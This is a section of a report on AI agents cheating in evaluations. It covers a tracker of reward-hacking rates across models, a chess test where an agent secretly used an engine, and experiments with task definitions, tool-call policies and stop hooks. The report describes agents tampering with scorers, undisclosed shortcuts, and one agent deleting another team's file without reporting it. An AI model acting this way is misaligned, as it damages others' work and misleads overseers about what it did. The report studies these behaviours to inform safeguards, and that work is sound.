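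### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on reward hacking and defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists three kinds of behavior that count:

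- tampering with the scorer
- reaching a goal in a way that undermines it
- crossing a boundary that the agent should not cross

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

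These rates do not measure gamed unit tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. That is serious misconduct, but a protected test would not have prevented it.

The uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among the leading models means little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for this uncertainty to matter. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

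A model that rarely cheats can still make many mistakes. Opus 5.5 left a third of its BOBA-Bench chains with a failing hidden test, and most silent misses on the benchmark came from errors the agents had not detected.

### Clearer rules and fixed limits

Some apparent cheating comes from an unclear task. An agent told only to "make the tests pass" has not been told to leave the tests alone. Anthropic's sample context file supplies the missing instruction with the line "If a test fails, fix the code, not the test."

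Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested how much a definition can change a model's behavior. OpenAI's Astra played chess in an evaluation of its ability, with a chess engine available on the machine. It used the engine in all 20 games without disclosing it. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself. After reading it, Astra played five games without the engine and lost them all. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, even with only five games in the second test. But the test covered one model and one loophole that Hoang already knew about, and a developer cannot write definitions that rule out every shortcut in advance.

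Agents also break rules when following them means failing the task. Some of Matter's agents cheated despite a rule against fake packages, but none did in a harness that also let them report the problem and end the run. A stop hook that requires checks to pass, without that option, could encourage the cheating it is meant to prevent.

Limits outside the model do not depend on its cooperation. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang told five leading models to cheat and found that applying one fixed policy to their tool calls cut successful cheats by roughly 79%. Dang's employer, Cogent, published the result, and the test was unusual because the models were ordered to cheat. The result supports using protected files to defend against tampering but does not show that the remaining code was correct.

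### Whether enforced checks produce more correct code

The closest experiments tested other kinds of enforced feedback, not a stop hook or a merge gate. SWE-agent used a compulsory linter, BOBA-Bench provided outside verdicts from hidden tests, and Xu and Wu used warnings about tests that prove nothing. Only the outside verdicts clearly led to more correct code.

The BOBA-Bench trajectories give a rough estimate of how much a stop hook could help. In at least one in seven of the silent misses that Cuadron and Gupta sampled, the agent's own results showed a test failing that later failed in grading too. A hook that ran those tests would have blocked these submissions, although the agent might not have found the right fix. In most of the misses, the agent's last test run passed, so rerunning the same tests would have changed nothing.

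Teams that want to measure how the hook affects reliability need a standard separate from the tests it runs. Anthropic suggests tracking how many agent-written changes pass CI at the first attempt, but if the hook runs the same tests as CI, that number should rise even if the tests miss as many mistakes as before. Anthropic also suggests tracking the share of changes that cause failures after release, which takes longer to collect but measures reliability more directly. A better-controlled experiment would give the same agent the same tasks with and without the hook and grade both sets of results with hidden tests.
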